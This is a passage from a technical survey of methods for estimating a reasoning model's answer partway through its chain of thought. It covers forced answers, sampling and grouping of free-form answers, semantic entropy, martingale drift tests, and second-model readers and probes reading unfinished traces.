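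Zhai and colleagues found that more than 70% of the traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500 had a correct forced answer somewhere in the first tenth of the trace. Yet in a separate test on correct traces from all four models, accuracy reached 75% to 85% only when the prefix covered at least half of the trace. Some answers may have been right early and wrong later, although the gap could also partly reflect the other two models and a possible difference in the source of the answers. Carlon and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts an answer as stably correct only if it is right at a given cut and at every later cut they test.

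Because $k$ starts at 1, the protocol never tests zero steps, and a model that needed no reasoning would receive the same $k^*$ as one that needed the opening step. Opening steps often restate the problem, and repeating a question can itself improve an immediate answer. So a $k^*$ of 1 does not show that the first step contained the answer, or even that it helped.

The way Zhai and colleagues divide traces into steps is a less likely explanation. When they repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 with four different minimum step lengths, redundancy stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. But those figures are about seven points above the 69.0% they report for the same model and benchmark in their main results.

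The stop prompts are nearly identical and the token caps are the same, so neither is likely to explain much of the difference in results. The remaining candidates are the models and the end-of-thinking token. The studies have no model in common, and neither tested the same prefixes with and without the token. To separate these explanations, researchers could take one set of traces from Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B and force answers after zero steps, one step and 10% of the tokens, with and without the end-of-thinking token. They would need to score every trace, including those that end in a wrong answer.

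### What to report

A study that uses forced answers should give:

- the exact stop prompt, how the researchers chose it, and results for at least one other wording;
- whether they inserted an end-of-thinking token, and whether the model could decline to answer;
- the token cap, the decoding method and the rule for extracting the answer;
- the share of outputs with no usable answer, or the total probability on the valid options;
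- how they placed the cuts, and how many traces had already finished at each one;
- the no-trace baseline under the same prompt and cap;
- accuracy at every cut, for all traces and for correct traces separately, along with the first correct cut and the point after which the answer stays correct;
- how often the forced answer after a complete trace matches the model's own final answer.

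## How are free-form answers turned into probabilities?

When a question has lettered options, the model's logits give the probability of every option in one pass. For an open question, a single forced answer doesn't show how likely the other answers were, so researchers usually force many answers from the same prefix and estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears.

### Counting sampled answers

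The procedure at one cut is as follows:

1. Append the stop prompt to the prefix and sample $N$ completions. The sampling must be random, because taking the most likely token each time would give the same completion $N$ times.
2. Normalise each answer by removing stray spaces, final punctuation and units.
3. Group the completions that give the same answer, with a separate group for outputs that contain no usable answer.
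4. Divide the size of each group by $N$.

If $n_a$ of the completions give answer $a$, the estimate is

$$\hat f_k(a) = \frac{n_a}{N}$$

where $f_k(a)$ is the probability that the forced answer after $k$ tokens is $a$. The same steps applied to free continuations estimate $p_k(a)$, the probability that the model eventually answers $a$.

The estimate depends heavily on step 3. Suppose the stop prompt in the counting example lets the model choose its own wording, and ten completions read "12" (twice), "12.", "2 × 6", "twelve", "18" (three times), "24" and "I still have to count the rest".

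| Grouping rule | 12 | 18 | 24 | Other strings | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exact match without punctuation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Symbolic equality | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Same meaning | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The same completions give 18 as the leading answer under exact match and 12 under the last two rules. If the researcher also drops the completion without an answer, the share of 12 rises to 0.56.

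### Deciding which answers are the same

Exact match is enough for option letters, and Wang and Zhu use it for GPQA. For MATH-500, they use algebra software to test for symbolic equality. This can match "2 × 6" to "12" but normally not "twelve" to "12", and it doesn't help with names or sentences.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by mutual entailment, meaning that each answer logically implies the other. A small classifier labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction, and the answers match only if both labels are entailment. The classifier's input includes the question, because "Paris" alone states nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." In a check against 300 hand-labelled generations, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set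 of questions and 95.5% on another.

To save time, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The assumption holds for strict mutual entailment, apart from classifier errors, but fails for looser rules, such as one that groups compatible answers. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other, so the groups would depend on which answer came first.

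The strict rule can also separate answers that a person would treat as the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a television service was launched. Some sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put the two kinds of answer in different groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter for that question.

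A general-purpose language model can act as the judge instead. It can recognise that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same answer, and its instructions can specify how much precision the question requires. But its mistakes can be harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares a person's groupings with those of a language model, an entailment classifier and a method based on numerical representations of meaning. The three methods' scores for agreement with the person ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and none scored highest on every measure.

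Kuhn and colleagues developed their grouping to measure uncertainty. They add up the probabilities of all the wordings in a group $c$ and compute the entropy of the result, which they call semantic entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. In one published example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, while merging the first two gives 0.33.

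Farquhar and colleagues also use a version that needs only the group counts from about ten samples. Over 30 combinations of model and task, the standard version gave a wrong answer a higher entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. But entropy doesn't show which answer is most probable. A model that gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 18 a probability of 0.1 has the same entropy as one with the two probabilities reversed. It also doesn't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

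### Scoring a list of candidates

A researcher can also list possible answers and compute the probability of each from its tokens. If "umbrella" consists of the tokens "um" and "brella", its probability is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given "um". For a short list, this takes far less compute than sampling, and it can measure probabilities too small to estimate from any practical number of samples.

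The calculation must include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the score for "4" also counts every other answer that begins with the token "4", such as 49 and 406.

Longer answers tend to score lower because the score is the product of the token probabilities, and each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.3 scores higher than a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7, because the product for the longer answer is only 0.24. Some researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.3 and 0.7 and reverses the order. Unlike the product, which is the probability of that exact string, the geometric mean isn't the probability of any event. Kuhn and colleagues note that the correction has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that uncertainty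 does not depend on length. When an answer can be worded in many ways, it is better to add up the probabilities of those wordings.

A list can also omit the answers the model gives. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, scored a one-billion-parameter model on questions from a quiz show that asks for the most popular answers in a survey. The probabilities of the listed survey answers added up to almost zero, because the model nearly always wrote something else. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one would have hidden this, as with option letters. Jo instead generated 100 answers per question and grouped them. For about 30% of the questions, no group matched a survey answer.

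The model itself can supply the list of possible answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They gave it an empty reasoning phase, opened the answer field and read the probabilities of possible answers from the logits. These probabilities closely matched how often each answer appeared when they sampled forced answers, with a correlation of 0.982. The logits also revealed plausible answers that 50 samples had missed.

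In a later experiment they kept the eight most probable answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. The entropy of these eight probabilities cannot exceed $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, and the highest value they report is 2.1, which equals this limit after rounding. So on at least one question the eight answers were almost equally likely, and the next most probable answers, which they dropped, may have been nearly as likely.

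Asking the model to describe the answers it considers possible takes less computation. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether such descriptions match the answers a model gives when sampled. To compute their score, SelfReflect, they hide one word of a newly sampled answer and have a judging model predict it, once given the description and once given 50 earlier samples. A description scores better when the two sets of predictions are closer.

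Experiments on factual questions tested whether 20 models, including four reasoning models, could describe the answers they were considering. Descriptions written in one go were not consistently better than the model's most likely answer alone. On 36% of the questions put to Qwen2.5-72B, the samples agreed on one answer but a description written after step-by-step reasoning named several. The models did better when they summarised 10 or 20 of their own sampled answers. So a model's account of what it is considering is not a reliable substitute for sampling.

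### How many samples are enough

With few samples, the estimate $\hat p$ can be far from the true probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more, whatever the value of $p$:

$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Wang and Zhu cite this inequality for their eight continuations and state that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true value with a probability of at least 91%. But with $N = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-1}$, or about 0.74, so the inequality guarantees a probability of only 26%. To guarantee 91%, they would need 25 continuations, or an error margin of 0.44 with eight.

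The inequality is pessimistic, and the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of an error of at most 0.25:

| True probability | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 88.4% | 97.1% |
| 0.45 | 84.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.50 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.90 | 96.2% | 99.7% |

With eight samples, the chance that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true probability falls to about 82% when the true probability is just above or below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the chance is higher only because two or six successes out of eight give an error of exactly 0.25, which counts as within the margin. So the 91% figure holds for some probabilities but not all. Elsewhere Wang and Zhu give a margin of 0.30, which matches the usual formula for a 95% interval when the true probability is 0.75.

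These errors hardly affect the averages over 500 problems, but they do affect decisions about single problems. Wang and Zhu's system stops a thinking model at the first cut where at least six of eight continuations give the required answer. If each continuation had a 0.6 chance of giving that answer, at least six would do so 32% of the time. If the chance stayed at 0.6 throughout the trace, the system would stop the model at one of the nine cuts 97% of the time. Taking the first correct forced answer as decisive causes the same inflation.

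Rare answers need many more samples to detect. All $N$ samples miss an answer of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.02$, this is 72% with 16 samples and 36% with 50. It takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. The extra answers that Sarfati and colleagues found in the logits may therefore be rare answers that the model would have produced with more sampling.

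### Following the distribution through a trace

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate the distribution over eventual answers at many points in a trace. They call the resulting sequence an answer-distribution trajectory:

$$\mathcal{T} = (p_0, p_1, \dots, p_K)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution before any reasoning and $p_K$ is the distribution after the complete trace. They sample 16 continuations after every 16 tokens. A trace of 240 tokens needs 256 continuations, and one of 5,000 tokens would need about 5,000.

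They describe a trajectory by how many answers are in contention, how often the leading answer changes, how far the probabilities move, and when one answer takes a lasting lead. They measure the effective number of answers in contention as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution. This equals 2 when two answers each have probability 1/2. It depends strongly on how answers are grouped. The ten completions in the earlier table give 6.3 effective answers under exact match and 3.2 when grouped by meaning.

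The study covers sixteen open models and four sets of school maths and science questions. Models with similar accuracy often reached their right answers in different ways. In some correct traces the right answer led from start to finish, while in others it took the lead later, or lost the lead and regained it. In some wrong traces the right answer never led, while in others it led early and then lost the lead.

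The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer answers in contention, fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment. In six matched pairs, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) shifted models toward the same pattern. Larger models also tended toward it, but the trend was weaker. A higher sampling temperature spread the probabilities out and delayed commitment.

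Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also report that the combinations with the shortest traces had the opposite profile, and conclude that the best profile depends on the goal. But accuracy in that group was only 18.6%, compared with 78.8% in the high-accuracy group, so its profile may simply reflect models failing at the task.

For every measure, differences between traces from the same model on the same task were the largest source of variation, making up about half to nine-tenths of the total variance. The researchers interpret this as real variation between individual traces, but they sampled only one trace per question, so it also includes differences between questions.

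Sampling error also adds to the reported movement. If a model is evenly split between two answers and never changes, two independent sets of 16 continuations will still differ by 0.14 on average in the share of each answer. The apparent leader will differ 64% of the time, counting a tie as a separate outcome. An even split is the worst case, but some of the reported movement must be sampling noise. Most of the sixteen models were not reasoning models, and the traces were at most 600 tokens long, so the profiles may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

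### Why probabilities of eventual answers should not drift

The probabilities in an answer-distribution trajectory obey a rule that forced answers need not follow. Before the model writes its next token $t$, the chance that it ends at answer $a$ is an average over the tokens it might write:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{prefix}_k)\, P(a \mid \text{prefix}_k, t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{k+1}(a) \mid \text{prefix}_k\,\right]$$

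So the probability can rise or fall in any one trace, but its average next value equals its present value, which makes the sequence of probabilities a martingale. When $a$ is the right answer, this gives the earlier result that the chance of eventually being correct should neither rise nor fall on average.

For forced answers with stop prompt $s$, the corresponding quantities are

$$f_k(a) = P(a \mid \text{prefix}_k, s), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,f_{k+1}(a)\,\right] = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{prefix}_k)\, P(a \mid \text{prefix}_k, t, s)$$

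The stop prompt replaces the next token in the first expression and follows that token in the second. These are different texts, so no rule of probability makes the two results equal.

In the counting example, suppose the model's next step is either to count the numbers without a zero or to recheck the numbers that contain one:

| Point in the trace | Chance of this step | Free continuation ends at 18 | Forced answer is 18 |
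|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut | | 0.875 | 0.10 |
| After counting the second case | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| After rechecking the first case | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average after the step | | 0.875 | 0.45 |

The free average is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.875$, the same as its value at the cut. The forced average rises from 0.10 to 0.45, so a researcher who knew these numbers could predict at the cut that the forced probability of 18 would probably go up.

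Drift can therefore be used to test whether an extraction method measures the probability of the model's eventual answer. If it does, its estimates for any fixed answer should not rise or fall on average over many traces. If the average does drift, either the method doesn't measure that probability or the experiment breaks one of the rule's conditions. The original trace and the continuations must use the same sampling settings and the same limit on total length. The sample must include all traces, because keeping only those that end at 18 would raise the average after the step from 0.875 to 0.89. The final answers of traces that finish early must stay in the average. The cuts must not depend on what comes later, which rules out cutting at 10% or 90% of the finished length.

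Passing the test proves little, because a method that ignored the trace and returned the no-trace baseline at every cut would also show no drift.

The test for drift has to follow one fixed answer, because the leading answer's probability can rise without drift. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to raise either one to 0.9 and lower the other to 0.1. Each answer's probability still averages 0.5, but the leader's rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Useful reasoning is expected to increase confidence in this way.

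The rule also casts doubt on Wang and Zhu's suggestion that continuations succeed less often near the end of a trace because later tokens disturb an answer the model had already reached. A continuation from the halfway point also has to write the second half, so its success rate already includes the same risk of disturbance. The drop more likely comes from the protocol, either from the token limit or from placing cuts according to the finished trace's length.

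By the same reasoning, most of the accuracy gain from their early-exit system probably comes from the majority vote over eight continuations, or from differences in the protocol. They attribute the gain partly to stopping the model before it switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and they found 29 problems on which a full trace had done this. But other traces go from wrong to right, and under matched conditions a single continuation should on average be no more accurate than the original trace.

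### Measured drift

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift in what models write. A rational reasoner's beliefs should also form a martingale, since anyone who expects to become more confident later should already be more confident now. For each step of reasoning, they compared the belief before it, $b_{\text{prior}}$, with the change that followed, $\Delta b$, and fitted a straight line:

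$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to move up relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers, each with three different system prompts. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 setups that used chain-of-thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 would rise by 0.05 more in one step than a belief of 0.3. Forecasts were less accurate in setups with larger scores, but this correlation does not show that entrenchment caused the errors.

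Random errors in the belief measurements are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If a measured belief is too high by chance, the next one will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. The same effect would also lower scores computed from small samples of continuations. If a tenth of the variance in $b_{\text{prior}}$ were independent noise, a model with no drift would score about −0.1.

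He and colleagues obtained the beliefs by having GPT-4o rate the confidence expressed in the reasoning. Their score therefore describes $R_k$, the answer that the text supports for a reader, rather than $p_k$. A model can write with predictably growing conviction even though the probabilities of its eventual answers always satisfy the martingale property exactly.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long output, and measured the model's probability for each option before each answer. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the output with a few answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the early drift.

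This drift doesn't contradict the rule for eventual answers. The rule concerns one fixed future event, the answer at the end of the trace, whereas each probability in this experiment concerns a different event, the next answer in the list. Forced answers are like the list because every cut produces a new answer on its own branch.

### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues compared the answers a forecasting model gave when forced to answer before any reasoning with those it gave after reasoning freely. They ran each question ten times in each condition. The forced answer matched the most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different news source. They conclude that reasoning mostly confirms a forecast the model has already made.

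The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a single free answer matches the most common one. For a smaller model from the same family, that rate ranged from 66% at the lowest sampling temperature to 30% at a much higher one. If the larger model is similar, an answer forced without reasoning matches the most common free answer about as often as another free answer would. That would strengthen their conclusion, but they do not report the comparison for the larger model.

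Agreement also doesn't show that the model had stored the answer before the stop prompt. Most of the prompts included news articles, and the smaller model was right on at least 86% of questions when the correct answer appeared in the articles, compared with about 30% when it didn't. The larger model may likewise have found many of its forced answers in the articles after the stop prompt.

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

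Sarfati and colleagues used the entropy of the forced answers to decide which questions deserved reasoning. They divided the main test questions into thirds:

| Entropy of forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A classifier based on the entropy and similar signals let the model answer at once when the forced distribution was concentrated. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The researchers also propose that the model look up more evidence for high-entropy questions, arguing that reasoning barely helps there. But the gain from reasoning in the high-entropy third was four points, the same as in the middle third, where they recommend reasoning.

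## What does a second model learn from reading an unfinished trace?

All the methods described so far run the reasoning model again, but a reader model needs only the text. The researcher gives a separate language model the question, the prefix and an instruction, then records its reply. This works even when the researcher can't restart the reasoning model or see its logits. But most readers can also try to answer the question themselves, so the reply depends heavily on the instruction.

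### Three tasks that look alike

Researchers can ask a reader to report the answer the text has reached, to predict the model's final answer, or to solve the problem with help from the prefix. They could use the counting example, cut after "That makes 12," and a variant in which the trace wrongly says that the zero can go in any of three places. If the model doesn't notice the mistake, it will end at 24.

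| Instruction | Cut after "That makes 12," | Cut after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Report the answer in the text | 12, or no answer if partial results don't count | No answer |
| Predict the model's answer | 18 | 24, unless the reader expects the model to notice |
| Solve the problem | 18 | 18 |

Reporting estimates $R_k$, predicting estimates $p_k(a)$ and solving estimates $a^*$. Changing a few words in the question is enough to switch between these tasks: "Which answer does the text reach?", "Which answer will the writer reach?" and "Which answer is right?" If researchers score the replies against the correct answer, they reward solving, even when the instruction asks for a report or a prediction.

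Predicting a model's answer is hard to separate from solving the question. A capable model usually gets easy questions right, so a reader can often predict its answer by working out the correct one.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a judging model a strict reporting task. The judge received the correct answer and a trace split into ten segments, and had to find the earliest segment that states this answer in full. It was not allowed to solve the problem, infer an unstated answer or combine remarks from separate steps. Its labels matched a manual check in all 100 examples. A judge that already has the correct answer doesn't need to work it out, but it will miss any wrong answer that the trace favours. Giving it the model's eventual answer instead would fix that.

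### A reader told not to solve the question

Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as their reader. They gave it the question, the four options and the prefix, and asked which option the model was "most likely" to choose if it finished reasoning, a question that, taken alone, calls for a prediction.

Under the prompt's rules, the reader must not solve the question and may use only evidence in the text. It must treat discussion of an option as neutral, because models often review every option before they favour one. It should look for phrases such as "it must be" or "this is unlikely". If it finds no clear signal, it should return "N/A" rather than guess early.

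With these rules, the reader reports which answer the text leans towards. Suppose a trace on an easy history question is still describing the options one by one. An unrestricted forecaster would name the correct option, since a strong model will probably choose it, but this reader should return "N/A". Boppana and colleagues allowed that reply so that the reader would have no incentive to compute an answer. Elsewhere they describe the task as deciding whether the model has committed to an answer. That differs from both forecasting the final answer and reporting which way the text leans, since a trace can lean towards B without committing to it and then end at C.

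How early the reader names an option depends partly on how cautious the prompt makes it, so the prompt affects any comparison with the timing of forced answers. The reader's accuracy at a given point depends on both how often it names an option and how often that option is right, so studies should report both rates.

The listed phrases suit verbal arguments about options better than calculations. For example, "two places" and "six ways" imply 12 without expressing a preference. The reply is also a single letter, so it gives no probabilities.

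On some tasks, "N/A" is the right reply for most of the trace. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for final answers in models' activations and found that, on a digit-counting task, the precise answer emerged only one step before the reasoning ended. A second model that named the answer much earlier would probably have solved the task itself. Telling it not to solve the task may not prevent this, so researchers have to test for such leakage separately.

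### A judge told to determine the answer

Zhai and colleagues repeated their redundancy measurements with an outside judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. They gave the judge the problem and the prefix and told it to "determine the final answer to the problem" based "ONLY" on the reasoning provided, and to output only the boxed answer.

The word "ONLY" suggests that the judge should just report an answer, but the rest of the sentence is an instruction to solve the problem. The prompt doesn't allow "N/A", so when the prefix contains just an opening step, the judge has to solve the problem or guess. It has to do this without written working, so the judge is itself under forced answering. In the counting example, the judge would be marked wrong if it obeyed the restriction and right if it ignored it and finished the count.

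Redundancy is the share of steps that come after the first correct answer, so a lower figure means that more of the trace was necessary:

| Model and benchmark | Own forced answers | Outside judge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 77.8% | 58.1% | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 10.8 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.0% | 60.2% | 30.8 |
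| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 67.5% | 34.1% | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 52.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GSM8K | 90.6% | 33.5% | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, MATH-500 | 90.9% | 31.0% | 59.9 |

Zhai and colleagues attribute the large gaps for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to "stylistic affinity". They think the model can extract an answer from its own kind of text when another model cannot. In the table, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking score almost the same on their own traces, so the gap is wider for Qwen3 because the judge scored much lower on Qwen3's traces.

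### Why the judge needed more of the trace

The greater ability of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking probably explains part of the gap. Both could usually answer correctly after their first step, so they must have supplied most of the solution themselves, and they may be better at that than gpt-4o-mini. Measuring how much better would require testing each model and the judge without a trace.

The same judge needed to read more of Qwen3's traces than of QwQ's, even though both models worked on the same problems and solved similar numbers of them. Ability alone can't explain this, so the text of the traces must differ, perhaps because Qwen3 states its results later.

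Familiarity with its own style may help a model read its own trace, but models seem to have little trouble reading an answer that another model has stated. Cheng and colleagues had three "provider" models write traces and four weaker "receivers" answer from longer and longer prefixes. Given complete traces, the receivers came on average within 0.17 percentage points of the providers' accuracy on AIME.

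With forced answers and a Qwen3 provider, the four receivers had almost the same results on AIME at every cut, although only two of them were Qwen3 models. If familiarity with Qwen3's style mattered much here, those two should have done better. Zhai and colleagues also report that the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace was enough for 100% judge accuracy. Any effect of style must therefore arise mainly in prefixes that have not yet stated the answer.

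A third candidate is the model's **access to its own computation**. When a model processes its own prefix again, it recomputes the same internal results as before, including any it never put into words. Its forced answer can use these results, whereas gpt-4o-mini computes different ones from the same text.

The judge is also prompted to rely only on the reasoning provided, while the reasoning model gets an open answer box and may use anything.

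Giving a second copy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking the trace as quoted text, with the judge's instructions, would separate some of these explanations. This copy would have the same ability and familiarity with the style, but its internal results would differ because different text would precede the trace. If it needed as much of the trace as gpt-4o-mini did, neither ability nor familiarity could explain the gap. If it did as well as the original model, the other two explanations would be unnecessary.

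Zhai and colleagues also compared the first correct cut trace by trace on MATH-500:

| Model | Traces compared | Model correct earlier | Same cut | Judge correct earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 345 | 48.7% | 28.4% | 22.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 320 | 81.9% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 102 | 51.0% | 10.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 48 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The Qwen3 row covers only 48 of the 314 traces in the main analysis, and the R1-Distill-7B row covers 102 of 261. Zhai and colleagues don't explain why the others are missing. The difference has the same direction in 46 of the 48 Qwen3 traces, so there is little doubt about the direction, but the average difference of 28 steps may not hold for the missing traces.

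The other rows show that a model does not always have the advantage on its own text. DeepSeek-R1 was correct first more often than the judge, but it needed 1.9 more steps on average, so the judge must have been far ahead in the traces where it was first.

### Readers that go on reasoning

Cheng and colleagues also let the receivers continue reasoning from the prefix before they answered, which tests solving with help. For each AIME problem that the provider solved, they found the first prefix from which a receiver answered correctly. When forced to answer, receivers first became correct at or after the point where the trace stated the answer in 94.5% of cases, but when free to continue reasoning, they first became correct before that point in 88.1%.

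For AIME, software counted the answer as stated once the right number appeared anywhere in the trace. That number can appear by coincidence before the model gives it as the answer, for instance as a partial result. These matches would inflate the 94.5% and lower the 88.1%, so the result for free reasoning is safer.

The prefix may have contributed little to some of the early successes, because the receivers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems on their own. To find out what helped, Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 prefixes that did not yet contain the answer but turned a receiver's failure into a success. A judging model classified 235 of them as mainly offering an approach, such as a useful equation, 234 as containing intermediate results, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Its labels matched a manual check in 42 of 50 cases.

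The receiver's own knowledge matters more on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, receivers forced to answer before seeing any of the trace differed in accuracy, and 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. A correct answer in this setting may reflect the receiver's own knowledge more than the content of the prefix.

Agreement among several receivers doesn't remove this problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a rule that stops the provider as soon as all four receivers give the same forced answer. On AIME, accuracy was 11.9 points lower than with the provider's full traces, and a third of the agreements came before the trace stated the correct answer. When the agreement had to last for two consecutive cuts, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with the full traces, and 91.7% of agreements came after the trace had stated the correct answer.

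### Predicting an answer that has no options

The receivers solved problems with free-form answers but did not try to predict what the provider would say. In a prediction task, the receiver would list the answers the provider might give, assign a probability to each, and reserve some probability for answers not on the list.

The original trace's final answer is only one sample, so it is an unreliable test of such a forecast. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues therefore recommend basing labels on many continuations.

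The total-variation distance can then measure how far the reader's forecast is from $p_k(a)$. In the counting example, a forecast of 0.7 for 18, 0.2 for 12 and 0.1 for 24 would have a distance of 0.175, because it underestimates the probability of 18 by that much.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, tested a related kind of prediction. A forecaster read one complete trace and its answer, then estimated how likely the model was to give the same answer if run again on the same question. In another task, it estimated how much the answer depended on each part of the question. Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on each version of a question to get the true values.

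GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made these forecasts by reading the traces. Forecasters trained starting from the weights of the model that wrote the traces were more accurate and used an estimated less than a ten-thousandth as much computation. The models that wrote the traces had only 7 and 2 billion parameters, so greater general ability was not enough to make GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 better forecasters.

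Levy and colleagues found that starting from the original model's weights was necessary for strong results. This may not mean that a model has an advantage on its own text, because the alternative they describe is a network with randomised weights, which has no knowledge of language. Starting from a different trained model of similar size would be a better test of familiarity. The forecasters also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, whereas the large readers had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

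### Finding the sentences that propose an answer

A judging model can also mark a trace's answer proposals, the sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* uses a procedure with four steps for maths problems:

1. The judge reads the whole trace and lists every distinct answer it proposes, including those the model later rejects.
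2. Software tags each sentence that contains one of these answers.
3. The judge reads the tagged trace and selects the sentences in which the model commits to an answer.
4. The researchers check by hand any trace in which the judge did not select the last tagged sentence.

For lettered options, software finds the letters directly and the judge skips the first step.

Under the instructions for the third step, the judge first identifies the quantity that the problem asks for. "That makes 12" would therefore not count, because 12 is only part of the total. Questions and symbol-only lines don't count either. "Maybe the answer is 5" doesn't count unless the sentence also states a decision to use that answer.

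On maths problems, 91% of the sentences the judge selected were proposals according to human labels, and the judge found 79% of all the proposals. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. The labels covered 60 traces from one model, and the researchers also used them to refine the prompts, so the judge may do less well on new traces.

Under these rules, about 87% of traces propose only one distinct answer. The count leaves out hedged guesses and any proposals the judge missed, so a model may have considered other answers in some of those traces.

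The judge also reads the trace to the end. On an unfinished trace, it could list only the answers proposed so far and could not tell whether the latest one was final. Depending on the reasoning model, 52% to 62% of the proposals before the last one came immediately before a word such as "Wait" or "But". A proposal shows the leading answer at that point in the trace, but the model often goes on to check it.

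### Readers and trained classifiers on nine hard tasks

Ivanova and colleagues published nine tasks designed to be difficult for a model that only reads a chain of thought. As the reader, they used GPT-5.2 and gave it a description of the task and sometimes a few examples. They compared it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and with a TF-IDF text classifier, which weighs how often distinctive words occur. The best of the trained methods beat the best reader on six of the nine tasks.

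One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from each prefix and kept the prefix only if at least 45 of them agreed. Every test prefix ended just before the model stated an answer, so even traces that would continue much longer looked nearly finished.

Half of the test prefixes were close to the end. Readers that gave a yes-or-no answer said yes for 97% to 100% of them. The score is the share of positive cases a method gets right times the share of negative cases it gets right, so random guessing scores 0.25 and always saying yes scores zero. The trained methods scored far higher.

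TF-IDF uses only the text, so lack of access to activations cannot fully explain why the readers failed on this task. The text contained useful clues that the readers missed or weighed badly. But the trained methods learned from 46,160 examples, and the test set contained only 58 prefixes. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that probes or word counts are better monitors in general, and they chose tasks on which readers tend to fail.

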